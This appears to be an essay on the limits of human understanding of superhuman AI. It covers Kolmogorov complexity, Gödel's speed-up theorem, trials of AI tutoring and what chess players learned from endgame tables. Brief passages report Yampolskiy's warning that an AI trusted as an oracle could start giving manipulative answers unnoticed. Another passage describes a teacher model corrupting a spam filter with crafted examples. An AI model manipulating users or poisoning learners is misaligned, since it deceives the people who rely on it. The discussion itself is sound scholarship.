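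Chomsky takes a more pessimistic view of the history of physics. Galileo and his successors thought they understood something when they could see how a machine might do it, with parts pushing on other parts. Newton's gravity acts across empty space without any such contact, and Newton himself called the idea an absurdity. In Chomsky's account, physicists never found out how this was possible. They got used to it, and settled for understanding their theories without understanding the world those theories describe. On this view, some of what looks like progress in understanding is really a lowering of standards. But a student of Newtonian gravity can still predict what would happen to the Moon's orbit if the Earth were heavier, which is much more than repeating a formula.

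The remaining aid to understanding is other people. Boudry and colleagues say that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012, but that the scientific community does. This is a fair description of how science gets done, though each member accepts most of the details on other people's word. Sharing the work like this succeeds when each part can be understood separately. An engineer who understands columns and a geologist who understands soil can judge a warehouse together, because each needs only the other's conclusions. If an explanation made sense only to someone who saw all its parts at once, adding more people would not help.

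### When the truth is too long

Even people who have all the concepts they need may be unable to take something in because there is too much of it. The standard measure of how much there is to take in is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then stops.

The string "01" repeated a million times has low complexity, because a one-line program prints it. Two million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about two million bits, because no description of them is much shorter than a full list. Changing the programming language changes these figures by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A string is compressible if some description of it is much shorter than the string itself.

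Most strings are not compressible, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n strings of n bits. There is one description of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, up to 2^(n − 11) of length n − 11, so there are 2^(n − 10) − 1 descriptions shorter than n − 10 bits. Each description specifies at most one string, so fewer than one in 2^10, or 1,024, of the n-bit strings have a description that short. With n = 20, for example, there are 1,048,576 strings and only 1,023 descriptions of fewer than 10 bits. This limit holds for any description language, although the choice of language affects which strings have short descriptions.

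Nobody can write a program that works out the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If somebody wrote one that was 100,000 bits long, perhaps another thousand bits of instructions would be enough to make it go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. There must be such a string, because only finitely many programs are a million bits or shorter. The extended program, about 101,000 bits long, would then print a string that no program of a million bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. If the original program were longer, the same argument would work with a larger number than a million.

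An adviser, like anyone else, can prove that a short description of a string works by running it, but has no general way to confirm that nothing shorter exists. Trying every shorter program won't work, because some of them never stop and there is no general way to identify which ones. Gregory Chaitin showed that for any consistent set of axioms of the usual kind, there is a level of complexity that the axioms can't be used to prove any particular string exceeds, although nearly all long strings do exceed it.

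### Short theorems with enormous proofs

In 1936, Kurt Gödel found a related limit, now called the speed-up theorem. Some short theorems have only enormously long proofs in a given system of axioms. For example, in a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, we can use a method Gödel had invented earlier to write a statement, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in this system with fewer than 10^100 symbols".

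1. Suppose that G did have a proof that short. Anyone could then verify the proof by a calculation inside the system, which would establish that G is false. The system would prove both G and its opposite, and so would be inconsistent. Since it is consistent, G has no such proof, which makes G true.
2. The system can nevertheless prove G. There are only finitely many strings with fewer than 10^100 symbols, and a proof can go through them one by one and confirm that none of them proves G.
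3. Every proof of G in the system must therefore have at least 10^100 symbols, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

But you have just read a short argument that G is true. It assumed that the system is consistent, which the system itself cannot prove, according to another of Gödel's theorems. If you add that assumption as a new axiom, G has a short proof. Gödel showed that a stronger system can shorten some proofs by any amount a computer could calculate, however large.

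G is an artificial statement, but Harvey Friedman later found a more natural one about sequences of trees, which are branching diagrams. The shortest proof of Friedman's statement from the usual axioms of arithmetic has a length of at least 2^2^2 and so on, a tower of powers about a thousand levels high. The statement also has a short proof from stronger axioms.

The speed-up theorem is therefore encouraging as well as discouraging. Some truths have hopelessly long proofs in one system of reasoning but short proofs in another, so a very long AI proof doesn't show that a theorem has no short one. Within a fixed system, a computer could in principle find a theorem's shortest proof by trying all the shorter candidates, though there would usually be far too many to try. Nobody has a comparable method for finding a new principle that would make a long proof short.

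### Are important truths like random strings?

The counting argument concerns strings picked at random, but people usually ask why something happens because they have noticed a pattern, and a pattern is a sign that a shorter description exists. For example, we can closely reproduce centuries of planetary observations from a few laws and the planets' masses, positions and speeds at one moment.

People also rarely need a complete description. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules. Nobody could list where they all are, and a full description of their state would be practically impossible to shorten. But you don't need that description to predict how the air's pressure will change. If you squeeze the air into half the space at the same temperature, the pressure roughly doubles, because the molecules hit each part of the walls twice as often.

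The answers to some important questions may depend on a mass of irregular detail. A drug might help one patient and harm another because of thousands of small differences between them that follow no general rule. An adviser could predict the outcome correctly but have no explanation shorter than the full list of those differences. We can't use mathematics to determine in advance which questions are like this.

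A short description may not help either. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a short program can use them to generate complete tables of perfect endgame play, so the tables have low Kolmogorov complexity despite their enormous size. But a player can know the rules without understanding why a particular move in the tables wins. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a co-author, who make the general point that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand. A page of random digits, for example, has high complexity but contains nothing to understand.

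### Yampolskiy's two impossibility arguments

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, uses such results to argue that people will never understand some decisions of advanced AI. His first claim, "unexplainability", is that for certain decisions no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His second, "incomprehensibility", is that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

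Yampolskiy illustrates unexplainability with a neural network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred facts and every weight in the network would be useless to the applicant, while mentioning only the top one or two facts would be inaccurate, because the rest also contributed and might have changed the result. A useful explanation must be shorter than the whole model yet keep everything relevant, and the counting argument shows that such compression is sometimes impossible. The system could make only decisions it can explain, but then it would sometimes have to forgo the best one.

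Whether the short explanation is accurate depends on the numbers. Suppose a simpler system adds up a hundred scores and refuses a loan to anyone whose total is below zero. An applicant's two worst scores are −40 and −30. If the other 98 scores can never add up to more than 50, the total cannot be higher than −20, so those two scores guarantee a refusal. An explanation that gave the two scores and that limit would be short and completely accurate about why the system refused the loan. If the other 98 could add up to 80, an explanation that gave only the two scores would be misleading.

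Yampolskiy's argument therefore applies to a full account of everything that went into a large network's decision, but not to every question about that decision. It applies even less to questions about the world or about numbers, such as why 2047 is not prime. The counting argument also shows only that some strings cannot be compressed, and a trained network is not a random string. Nobody has shown that the networks people use, or the answers they care about, are incompressible.

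An ideal explanation would prove that a decision was correct, as when a chess program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. Yampolskiy is right that proofs can be too long for anyone to survey. Yampolskiy also suggests that some concepts might require an IQ above 250, which no one has ever had. But IQ scores rank people against one another rather than measuring how hard a concept is.

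Yampolskiy then matches decisions with statements about whole numbers, and explanations with proofs. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof in a given system, so some decisions would have no explanation. This step is weak because, as Yampolskiy admits, the matching need not preserve what the decisions mean, so we can't infer anything definite about a loan or a medical treatment from an unprovable statement about numbers. Besides, if an AI reached a conclusion without a proof, it must have relied on something else, such as evidence or a long record of success, and it could report that.

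The queen sacrifice is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's conclusion that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable, since a good player can follow a forced checkmate. Still, people will often have to choose between an accurate account that nobody can take in and a simple one that leaves things out, and they may not be able to tell whether the omissions matter. Yampolskiy warns that if people get used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation, as if from an oracle, they will not notice when the AI starts giving wrong or manipulative ones.

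### Would people be like ants?

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer considers how bad the gap in understanding could be. He uses a series of fictional memoirs by humans to imagine what would happen if ants had somehow arranged for humans to serve them.

In the fourth memoir, the humans may study whatever they like but may not act in the world, so they can help the ants only by giving them information. Conitzer compares this to Bengio's Scientist AI. The humans are eventually able to tell the ants where food and predators are, though some ants still die because knowing where a predator is doesn't always let them avoid it. When a fungus strikes, the ants are helpless against it because the humans, who understand infectious disease, can't explain it to them.

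In the memoirs, Conitzer assumes that the gap is this wide and explores what would follow. Conitzer then considers the more hopeful view that AI will not go much further than people can follow, so that talented people could still understand any one subject after a lifetime of study, perhaps with an AI's help. Conitzer agrees that people have a great deal left to learn, but sees no good reason to be confident that they can understand everything important, citing quantum physics, which still lacks a good intuitive interpretation after a century. Boudry and colleagues emphasise how much intuition individual physicists acquire about the subject. Both observations can be correct, since physicists have become very good at predicting what quantum systems do but still disagree about what is going on in them.

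Unlike the ants, people can also act on advice they do not understand. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, began to isolate travellers from places with plague, about five centuries before scientists identified the bacterium that causes it. An adviser that could not explain the fungus to people might still persuade them to stay away from the infected. They would then depend on testimony, with all its risks, but they could still reduce their chance of infection.

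Understanding also comes in degrees, and we can test whether an explanation has given a person some, which we could not do with an ant. Suppose an AI explains its goals to you. Before and after the explanation, you try to rank five possible futures as the AI would, with a different set each time. Five futures make ten pairs, and by guessing you would put about five of the pairs in the right order. If you got five right before the explanation and nine right afterwards, you probably learned something from it, even if most of the AI's thinking is still beyond you.

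The AI should not choose the futures, because it could pick ones that happen to fit its explanation. As in any transfer test, a rule of thumb should not be enough to pass. Even a well-designed test can include only futures that somebody can describe to you, and Conitzer worries that a superintelligent AI would have options that do not fit human concepts at all.

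## How much can better teaching achieve?

Nobody knows where the limits of human understanding lie, but a good teacher takes most people further than a bad one. Commenters on the forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* debated how far the best possible teacher could take a student. In the post, two people imagine asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer and then having to tell the safe plans from the dangerous ones. Readers applied the argument to other tasks, such as beating a grandmaster at chess, and some discussed whether an oracle could write a chess book that would let a beginner beat strong players.

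The doubters argued that chess depends on looking ahead and on judging positions quickly. Strong players judge positions by intuition trained over years, and a beginner following written instructions would take hours over each move. One commenter imagined a beginner with a personal chess book written by God, and still expected Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, to win easily. Carlsen would see further ahead and remember more openings. Knowing what to do when two of the book's principles conflict takes practice, which the beginner would lack. The beginner would also overlook things, and advice to capture towards the centre is useless to someone who hasn't noticed the capture. The commenter added that players often get worse just after reading a chess book, until practice turns the advice into habit.

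The optimists replied that people have put far more effort into playing chess well than into explaining it, so existing books are poor evidence of how good the best possible one could be. Players already rely on concepts such as the discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. Someone who knows this concept can see a danger coming that they would otherwise have to calculate. The best possible book might introduce a hundred more such concepts, explained so well that they stick, and a beginner could then see which principle a strong club player's moves broke.

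A book could also help a beginner win games without teaching them anything. If the oracle could predict an opponent perfectly, half a page of moves to play in order would be enough. Against a less predictable opponent, the book would need a move for each reply the opponent might make. One commenter guessed that a beginner could memorise 1,000 moves from a well-designed book. If the opponent had only two plausible replies each time, the beginner would need one prepared move for the first turn, two for the second, four for the third and so on, for a total of 1,023 by the tenth turn. Most games last much longer, and the memorised moves would not prepare the beginner for a different opponent.

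The commenter who had imagined God's chess book also saw that the question matters beyond chess, because a safe oracle that could write a book to make people far better at chess might be able to write one to make them far better at AI safety research. The commenter dropped the objection when somebody mentioned machine teaching, a branch of computer science whose results seem to show that a good teacher can speed up learning enormously.

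### Choosing the best examples

Machine teaching is the formal study of how a teacher who already knows the answer can choose the best examples for a particular learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) opens with the standard case, in which a learner must locate a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 1/1000.

An egg sinks in fresh water and floats in strong brine. On a scale of saltiness from 0, for fresh water, to 1, for water that can't dissolve any more salt, the egg might start to float at 0.437. If a learner sees what the egg does at random strengths, the cut-off must lie between the strongest brine in which it sank and the weakest in which it floated. With n random strengths, the average gap between neighbouring ones is about 1/n, so the learner needs on the order of 1,000 examples to locate the cut-off to within about 0.001.

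A learner who can choose the strengths does much better. The egg floats at 0.5, so the cut-off is no higher than that. It sinks at 0.25 and at 0.375, and it floats at 0.4375. Each trial halves the remaining range, and ten trials cut it to 1/1024. A teacher who knows the answer only has to show that the egg sinks at 0.4365 and floats at 0.4375. Greater precision makes the difference larger:

| Source of the examples | To within 1/1000 | To within 1/1,000,000 |
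|---|---|---|
| Chance | about 1,000 | about 1,000,000 |
| The learner's own questions | about 10 | about 20 |
| A teacher who knows the answer | 2 | 2 |

*Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) had already used this kind of example. It suggested that the theory could be used to design the best lessons for human students, given a psychological model of how they learn.

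Two examples are enough only because the learner already knows that there is a single cut-off, below which the egg sinks and above which it floats, and reasons from the examples without error. A learner who thought the egg might sink again in even stronger brine would need more examples.

The learner also doesn't find out why the egg floats. To predict what a heavier egg of the same size would do, or whether sugar would work as well as salt, they would need to know that things float when they are less dense than the liquid around them. The two examples would let the learner pass a test on this egg in this brine, but not a transfer test.

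The teacher has to know how the learner learns. Suppose that one quantity rises in proportion to another and the true slope is 1. A learner who fits the data exactly can learn this from a single correct example. But many learning programs are designed to shrink their estimates towards zero, so that a few data points don't influence them too much. If a program halves the slope it sees, the teacher has to show it a slope of 2 for it to learn a slope of 1. If the teacher is wrong about the program and it actually divides the slope by three, it will learn a slope of 2/3 instead.

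In this case the most effective lesson is false, since the slope is not 2. Zhu and colleagues note that letting a teacher give false examples may raise ethical questions in education. They apply the same mathematics to an attacker who corrupts a spam filter by sending it specially written emails. An adviser that knew in detail how you learn could use that knowledge to teach you very well or to mislead you.

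A teacher who doesn't know the learner well can give a few examples, ask the learner to predict a new case, and use the answer to adjust the lesson. But no teacher can shorten an incompressible lesson, such as which of 1,000 mushrooms are poisonous when no rule predicts it.

Machine teaching supports the optimists about the chess book less than it seems to. A chess player needs to learn far more than one number, and nobody knows how much of good play follows patterns simple enough to teach. According to Zhu and colleagues, most machine teaching models also set no limit on the student's memory or computing power. The doubters' objection rested on those limits, so the commenter who dropped it did so too soon.

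### What holds human learners back

Working memory is what a person can hold in mind and work on at one moment. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and later estimates are closer to four. If you read the digits 149162536496481 once, you probably can't repeat all fifteen from memory. But they are the squares of the numbers from 1 to 9, written in order, and once you see this you can reproduce them easily. So how much fits into working memory depends on what a person already knows.

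William Chase and Herbert Simon found something similar in chess players in 1973. After looking at a position from a real game for five seconds, a master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. The master's memory was ordinary, but years of play had filled it with familiar patterns. This supports the optimists' idea that new concepts would let people take in more of a position. It also supports the doubters, because a pattern saves effort only when a player recognises it at sight, and reading a definition doesn't teach anyone to do that.

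Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. John Sweller, who developed cognitive load theory in the 1980s, separated the load that comes from the material itself from the "extraneous" load that comes from a poor presentation, such as a diagram whose labels are on another page. A better teacher can remove the extraneous load, but the load from the material shrinks only as the student learns to treat several things as one.

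AI tutors can add cognitive load as well as remove it. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a review of training in simulated surgery, combines four studies with 268 participants. Those taught by an AI tutor were rated slightly more skilled than those taught by an expert, but reported a higher extraneous load. But *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* cites a study of sixth-grade pupils in which chatbot explanations lowered the load. Help that suits a beginner can also hinder someone more advanced, which psychologists call the expertise-reversal effect.

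Even the clearest explanation can't make up for missing prerequisites. If an explanation relies on ten earlier ideas, and a student has an independent 90% chance of knowing each one, the student has only about a 35% chance of knowing all ten. An author has to guess which ideas readers know, but a private tutor can find out which ones a student is missing and teach them.

Experts are bad at guessing what others will understand, because they find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know. In a 1990 experiment at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs while others tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners recognised 3 out of 120. They heard only knocking, without the tune that the tappers could hear in their heads. Similarly, a chess master who writes that a move is "natural" sees reasons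 for it that the reader may not see.

Students also forget. Flashcard programs estimate when a learner is about to forget a word and show it again around then. Zhu and colleagues treat the timing as another problem in machine teaching. Computers already handle it well, but the learner still has to do the reviewing.

### What a tutor is worth

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that students with a private tutor did about two standard deviations better than students in ordinary classes. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, this gain would lift an average student above about 98% of the class. Bloom called the search for an affordable way to get the same result the "two sigma problem", after the Greek letter used for standard deviation.

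Later researchers could rarely match that figure. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* says Bloom's result was obtained under ideal conditions, and cites several meta-analyses that put the effect of human tutoring near 0.36 standard deviations. That would lift an average student above about 64% of the class, which is still a good gain for a school but much smaller than the one Bloom reported. People who build AI tutors still cite his figure. *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem*, which reports on AI tutors for pharmacy students, is one example. Students who used one of the tutors scored higher than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant.

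### When the AI is taken away

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested AI help in maths practice sessions with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. One group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface to the language model GPT-4. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only its notes and textbook. GPT Base raised scores on the practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%, according to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments.

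The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, and those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as the group without AI. Bastani and colleagues say students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". With GPT Tutor, scores during practice more than doubled, but almost none of that gain carried over to the exam. As *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out, the safeguards prevented most of the harm, but the trial did not show that they made students learn more.

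Experienced adults can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, and the others 67%. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what an AI writes. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average.

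Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and found that results varied with how people used the assistant. Those who let it do all the work finished fastest and averaged 39% on the quiz. Those who kept asking it to fix their errors took longest and averaged 24%. People who asked only about concepts, and wrote the code themselves, averaged 65%. People who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result had the highest average, 86%. Each group contained only a few people, and they had chosen their own way of working, so those who were already better learners may have asked better questions.

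In a university course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compared 75 students who got early access to an AI support system with 78 who got it later. Students with access did better on their homework. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the late group 71.5, a difference that chance could easily explain. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses records of millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform to argue that generative AI has reduced both the time students spend on problems and how much they learn from them. It also cites three experiments in which people who had AI help gave up sooner once they had to work alone.

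Some of these studies used older models, such as GPT-4. But a stronger model would not necessarily help, since it could do even more of the student's work.

### Tutors that leave the work to the student

The best-known positive result comes from a Harvard physics course. Greg Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues had 194 students learn two topics. Half learned the first from an AI tutor and the second in class, and the other half did the reverse. The classes were "active learning" sessions rather than lectures, with students working on problems together and an instructor giving feedback. Students learned more from the AI tutor. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Miller and Kestin put the gains at close to a standard deviation. According to KQED, a public broadcaster, the tutor encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. Students took the tests straight after the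 lessons, so the results don't show how much they remembered later.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the maths platform Eedi, compared AI tutoring with human tutoring among 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, the platform offered either a written hint or an online chat. A human tutor ran some of the chats, and in the others the AI model LearnLM drafted messages that a human tutor could change before sending. The tutors sent 76% of the drafts with almost no changes. They most often stepped in because LearnLM kept asking probing questions after the pupil had lost patience.

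After a chat with LearnLM or a human tutor, more than 90% of pupils got the same question right on their next attempt, compared with 65% after a hint. The first question on the next topic was a better test of learning. Pupils got it right 66.2% of the time after a chat with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a hint. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a plausible range from −1.4 to 12.4, so it was probably better but may not have been. Because people checked every message LearnLM wrote, the trial can't show how it would have done by itself.

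In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), the AI tutors worked without supervision. In the summer of 2026, 2,383 people took a practice test for the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test with new questions. AI tutoring raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about as well overall, though the researchers could not establish that the two were equally good for the verbal half of the exam. The cheapest AI tutor cost less than seven cents a session.

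Longer trials have also found gains. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports that pupils revising for GCSE science, which students in England usually take at 16, did 0.33 standard deviations better with an AI tutor called Medly than with their usual revision. But 31% of the pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group, which could have distorted the result.

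*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, with 7,200 students. Instructors built practice tutors, simulations and role-playing exercises for their own classes, and most of them required students to attempt a problem before seeing the answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to use the tools immediately or a term later. On exams without AI, the classes that used the tools improved on earlier years by about 0.3 standard deviations more than the others did. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a range from 0.06 to 0.59 for individual students, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked best.

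Li and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and the discouraging ones to the instructors' knowledge of their own classes. That may be part of the reason, but students can also benefit from an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later, both times without help. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and searching. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things, and they kept their advantage. The few who had AI write their essay got better marks for that essay, but not for another they wrote alone a week later.

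Contractor and Reyes did not assign people to different ways of using AI, so their comparison between users is weaker evidence than the overall gain, but other evidence agrees with it. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 competitive programmers and found patterns suggesting that supervised contests without AI admitted those who had used AI alongside practice and screened out those who had used it in place of practice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication by making their own attempts, which an AI judged before offering guidance. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, one of the largest effects in this literature.

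### Teaching what teachers already understand

All these systems taught things that human teachers already understood. Kestin gave the Harvard tutor the feedback notes he had prepared for his class. Eedi gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer. The GRE tutors planned their own lessons, but these covered arithmetic, algebra and vocabulary that people have taught for generations. Even Trio, which was new to the programmers, had a human designer and a manual.

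The trials therefore measure how well AI can deliver explanations that people already have. It can do this about as well as a human tutor, with a typical gain of about 0.3 standard deviations, and it is available at any hour for a tiny fraction of the cost. That could matter a great deal to most students, who have never had a private tutor. But a gain of this size gives no sign of the leap that the optimists hoped for from a perfect chess book.

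It doesn't refute them either, because these lessons gave the AI little chance to find a better explanation than the usual one. Even an AI that knew far more than any teacher would have little advantage in teaching school algebra. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, finds no significant difference between the effects of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and suggests that teaching tasks may rarely have needed the stronger model's abilities.

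A fair test of the optimists' claim needs a subject in which AI has worthwhile knowledge that no human teacher could explain. *Preparing for superintelligent AI tutors* looked for tasks at which AI outperformed people, but suitable ones were hard to find at the time. They are much easier to find now, and chess and Go players have been studying the play of stronger machines for years.

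## Have people learned from machines that outperform them?

Chess players have had perfect advisers for some positions since the 1970s. An endgame table gives the best move and the result for every position with a particular few pieces. The program that builds it works backwards, first marking every position in which Black is in checkmate. It then marks each position in which White can move to a marked one, and each in which Black must move to one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The marked positions are then exactly those from which White can force a win.

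The table does not include reasons. In one position, White has a king on d1 and a pawn on c3, and Black has only a king, on f8. White wins by moving the king to c2 but only draws by moving it to d2, the square beside c2. Haworth and Velliste (1998), in *Chess Endgames and Neural Networks*, explain that the move to c2 gains "the opposition". When two kings face each other with one square between them, neither can step closer, so the player who has to move must give way. Players have extended the idea to kings that are further apart. A player who understands it can find good moves in a great many positions, whereas memorising "c2" helps in only one of the 81,650 positions in which it is White's turn.

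People understood this ending long before computers, but not completely. According to Haworth and Velliste, even a strong master missed a win in it, and programmers who tried to replace the table with rules kept finding positions their growing lists of rules did not cover.

### What experts got out of the tables

In 1977 Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories presented a table for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook, with about four million positions. The queen nearly always wins with perfect play, and masters could normally beat any human defender. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, quote the AI pioneer Donald Michie's account of how two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to beat the table. They wanted to know the main ideas behind its defence, but nobody could tell them, because Thompson's program had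 worked out every position separately, an approach Michie (1985), in *Human Window on the World*, called the ultimate in "hammer and tongs" methods.

The American grandmaster Walter Browne also failed on his first attempt. He studied the ending, tried again, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move, just before his opponent could have claimed a draw. So an expert could learn something from the table's moves alone, though he had to find the ideas himself.

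Michie and the endgame scholar John Roycroft looked into this more carefully, in a project that Roycroft wrote up as *Expert against Oracle*. They chose the ending of two bishops against a knight, where players had believed since 1851 that the knight's side could often hold out by taking up a particular position near a corner. Another of Thompson's tables showed that the bishops almost always win, though it can take them 66 moves. Roycroft studied the ending, and Michie's group tested his play. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, report that he could not master all of it but achieved "at least partial mastery". It is hard to say how much the table helped, since nobody of similar strength studied the ending without one.

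The researchers then studied a harder ending, two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent thirteen grandmasters one of the longest winning lines in the table and asked them to divide it into phases, as a teacher might. Only three replied, and all asked the researchers not to make their comments public.

The most successful attempt to learn from the tables was a series of books by John Nunn, an English grandmaster, published between 1992 and 1995 and covering more than twenty of Thompson's endings. Haworth and Velliste credit Nunn with correcting earlier books, finding new patterns and turning raw data into advice that players can use at the board. The table could only confirm whether a given move won, so readers could learn from a machine that outperformed them only because Nunn had worked out which features of a winning position mattered and explained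 them.

### The human window

Michie wanted programs that would do some of Nunn's work. He observed that a computer can play an ending perfectly in very different ways. One program contains only the rules of chess and searches all the continuations. A person can read and understand such a program but could never carry it out, because there is too much to compute. Another program looks up each move in a table. A person could look up the moves in a printed copy the size of a telephone directory, but could not memorise it and would not understand the purpose of the moves.

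Some programs between these extremes divide positions into groups and apply a rule to each, while others break the ending into stages, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. Michie used the term "human window" for the part of this range where people can both understand a program and carry it out in their heads.

Michie (1982) compared three programs for a difficult classification task in chess. The comparison included a decision tree that a machine had worked out from examples. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question.

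| Method | Time (milliseconds) | Memory (thousands of words) |
|---|---|---|
| Searching ahead | 7.67 | 2.1 |
| Looking up a table | 1.12 | 67.7 |
| Machine-made decision tree | 0.96 | 2.5 |

The tree was the fastest and used only slightly more memory than the search. Van Emden and Vellino argue that this is to be expected. When both time and memory cost money, the cheapest program tends to lie between the extremes of time and memory use, where programs use something like concepts.

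But a program can be efficient for a computer and still make no sense to a person. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) recall in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* that chess experts had trouble understanding the decision trees that early programs learned for endgames, because the trees were so complex. Some tasks may have no human window, and Michie thought that researchers should find out, task by task, whether one exists. If the best moves in an endgame follow no pattern that people can use, nobody can reduce the table to a size that people can manage.

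### Michie's test for a machine that teaches

In 1988 Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A weak learner gets better at its task as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as written rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than they would have by studying the same data themselves. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends ultra-strong learning as a central goal for AI systems that do research.

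Michie's ultra-strong standard amounts to a transfer test with a comparison group. Suppose people who study only the examples get 60% of new cases right, and people who study the machine's explanation get 75%. The explanation has raised accuracy by 15 percentage points. If the second group gets 50% instead, the explanation has lowered accuracy by 10 points.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues gave the first demonstration almost thirty years after Michie's proposal. They tested 43 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had studied logic and the programming language Prolog. Twenty-two of them saw examples of a made-up chemical relation and tried to find the rule behind it. Thirteen wrote an answer, and one was correct. The other 21 students in the study averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions that required the rule. They then saw the rules a program called Metagol had learned from the same examples,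 and their average on a similar test rose to 5.24.

A second group of 21 students saw Metagol's rules without trying to find them first. They averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from the first group's average after seeing the rules. Practice on the first test therefore can't explain most of the improvement, which means people could use a rule they had been unable to find.

The chemistry problem disguised a familiar rule, that A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of one of B's parents. Listing mothers and fathers separately and replacing all the names with meaningless labels turns this into four rules that are hard to guess from examples. Metagol therefore gave the students an unfamiliar use of a concept they had known since childhood. In another of the team's experiments, 78 students read rules for family relations, some under meaningless labels. Those who could name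 the relation answered more questions correctly, which suggests that a machine's rule is easier to use when people can connect it to something they know. Neither experiment tested whether a machine can teach a concept that is new to everyone. Students could also have answered the questions by following the rules mechanically, as someone can run the Lucas–Lehmer test without knowing why it works.

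### When explanations made people worse

Ai and colleagues then tried to teach people a strategy. They disguised noughts and crosses as the "Island Game", in which players claim territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three of the same resource. The two games have the same structure, but few players would notice. A program learned how to win, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures.

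The program's rules refer to a "pair", which is two of your marks in a line whose third square is empty. You can win in two moves if the first leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. For example, if you hold two opposite corners in noughts and crosses and your opponent holds the centre and a third corner, taking the fourth corner blocks your opponent's diagonal and gives you a pair along each of two sides. Your opponent can block only one, so you win by completing the other.

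A three-move win takes more thought. Suppose you hold the top left corner and your opponent holds the middle of the top row. You take the bottom left corner, which makes one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and the block doesn't give them a pair. You then take the centre, which gives you two pairs, one on each diagonal. To find this win with the program's rule, you have to imagine a move and the reply to it, count both players' pairs, and then apply the whole rule for two-move wins to the resulting position.

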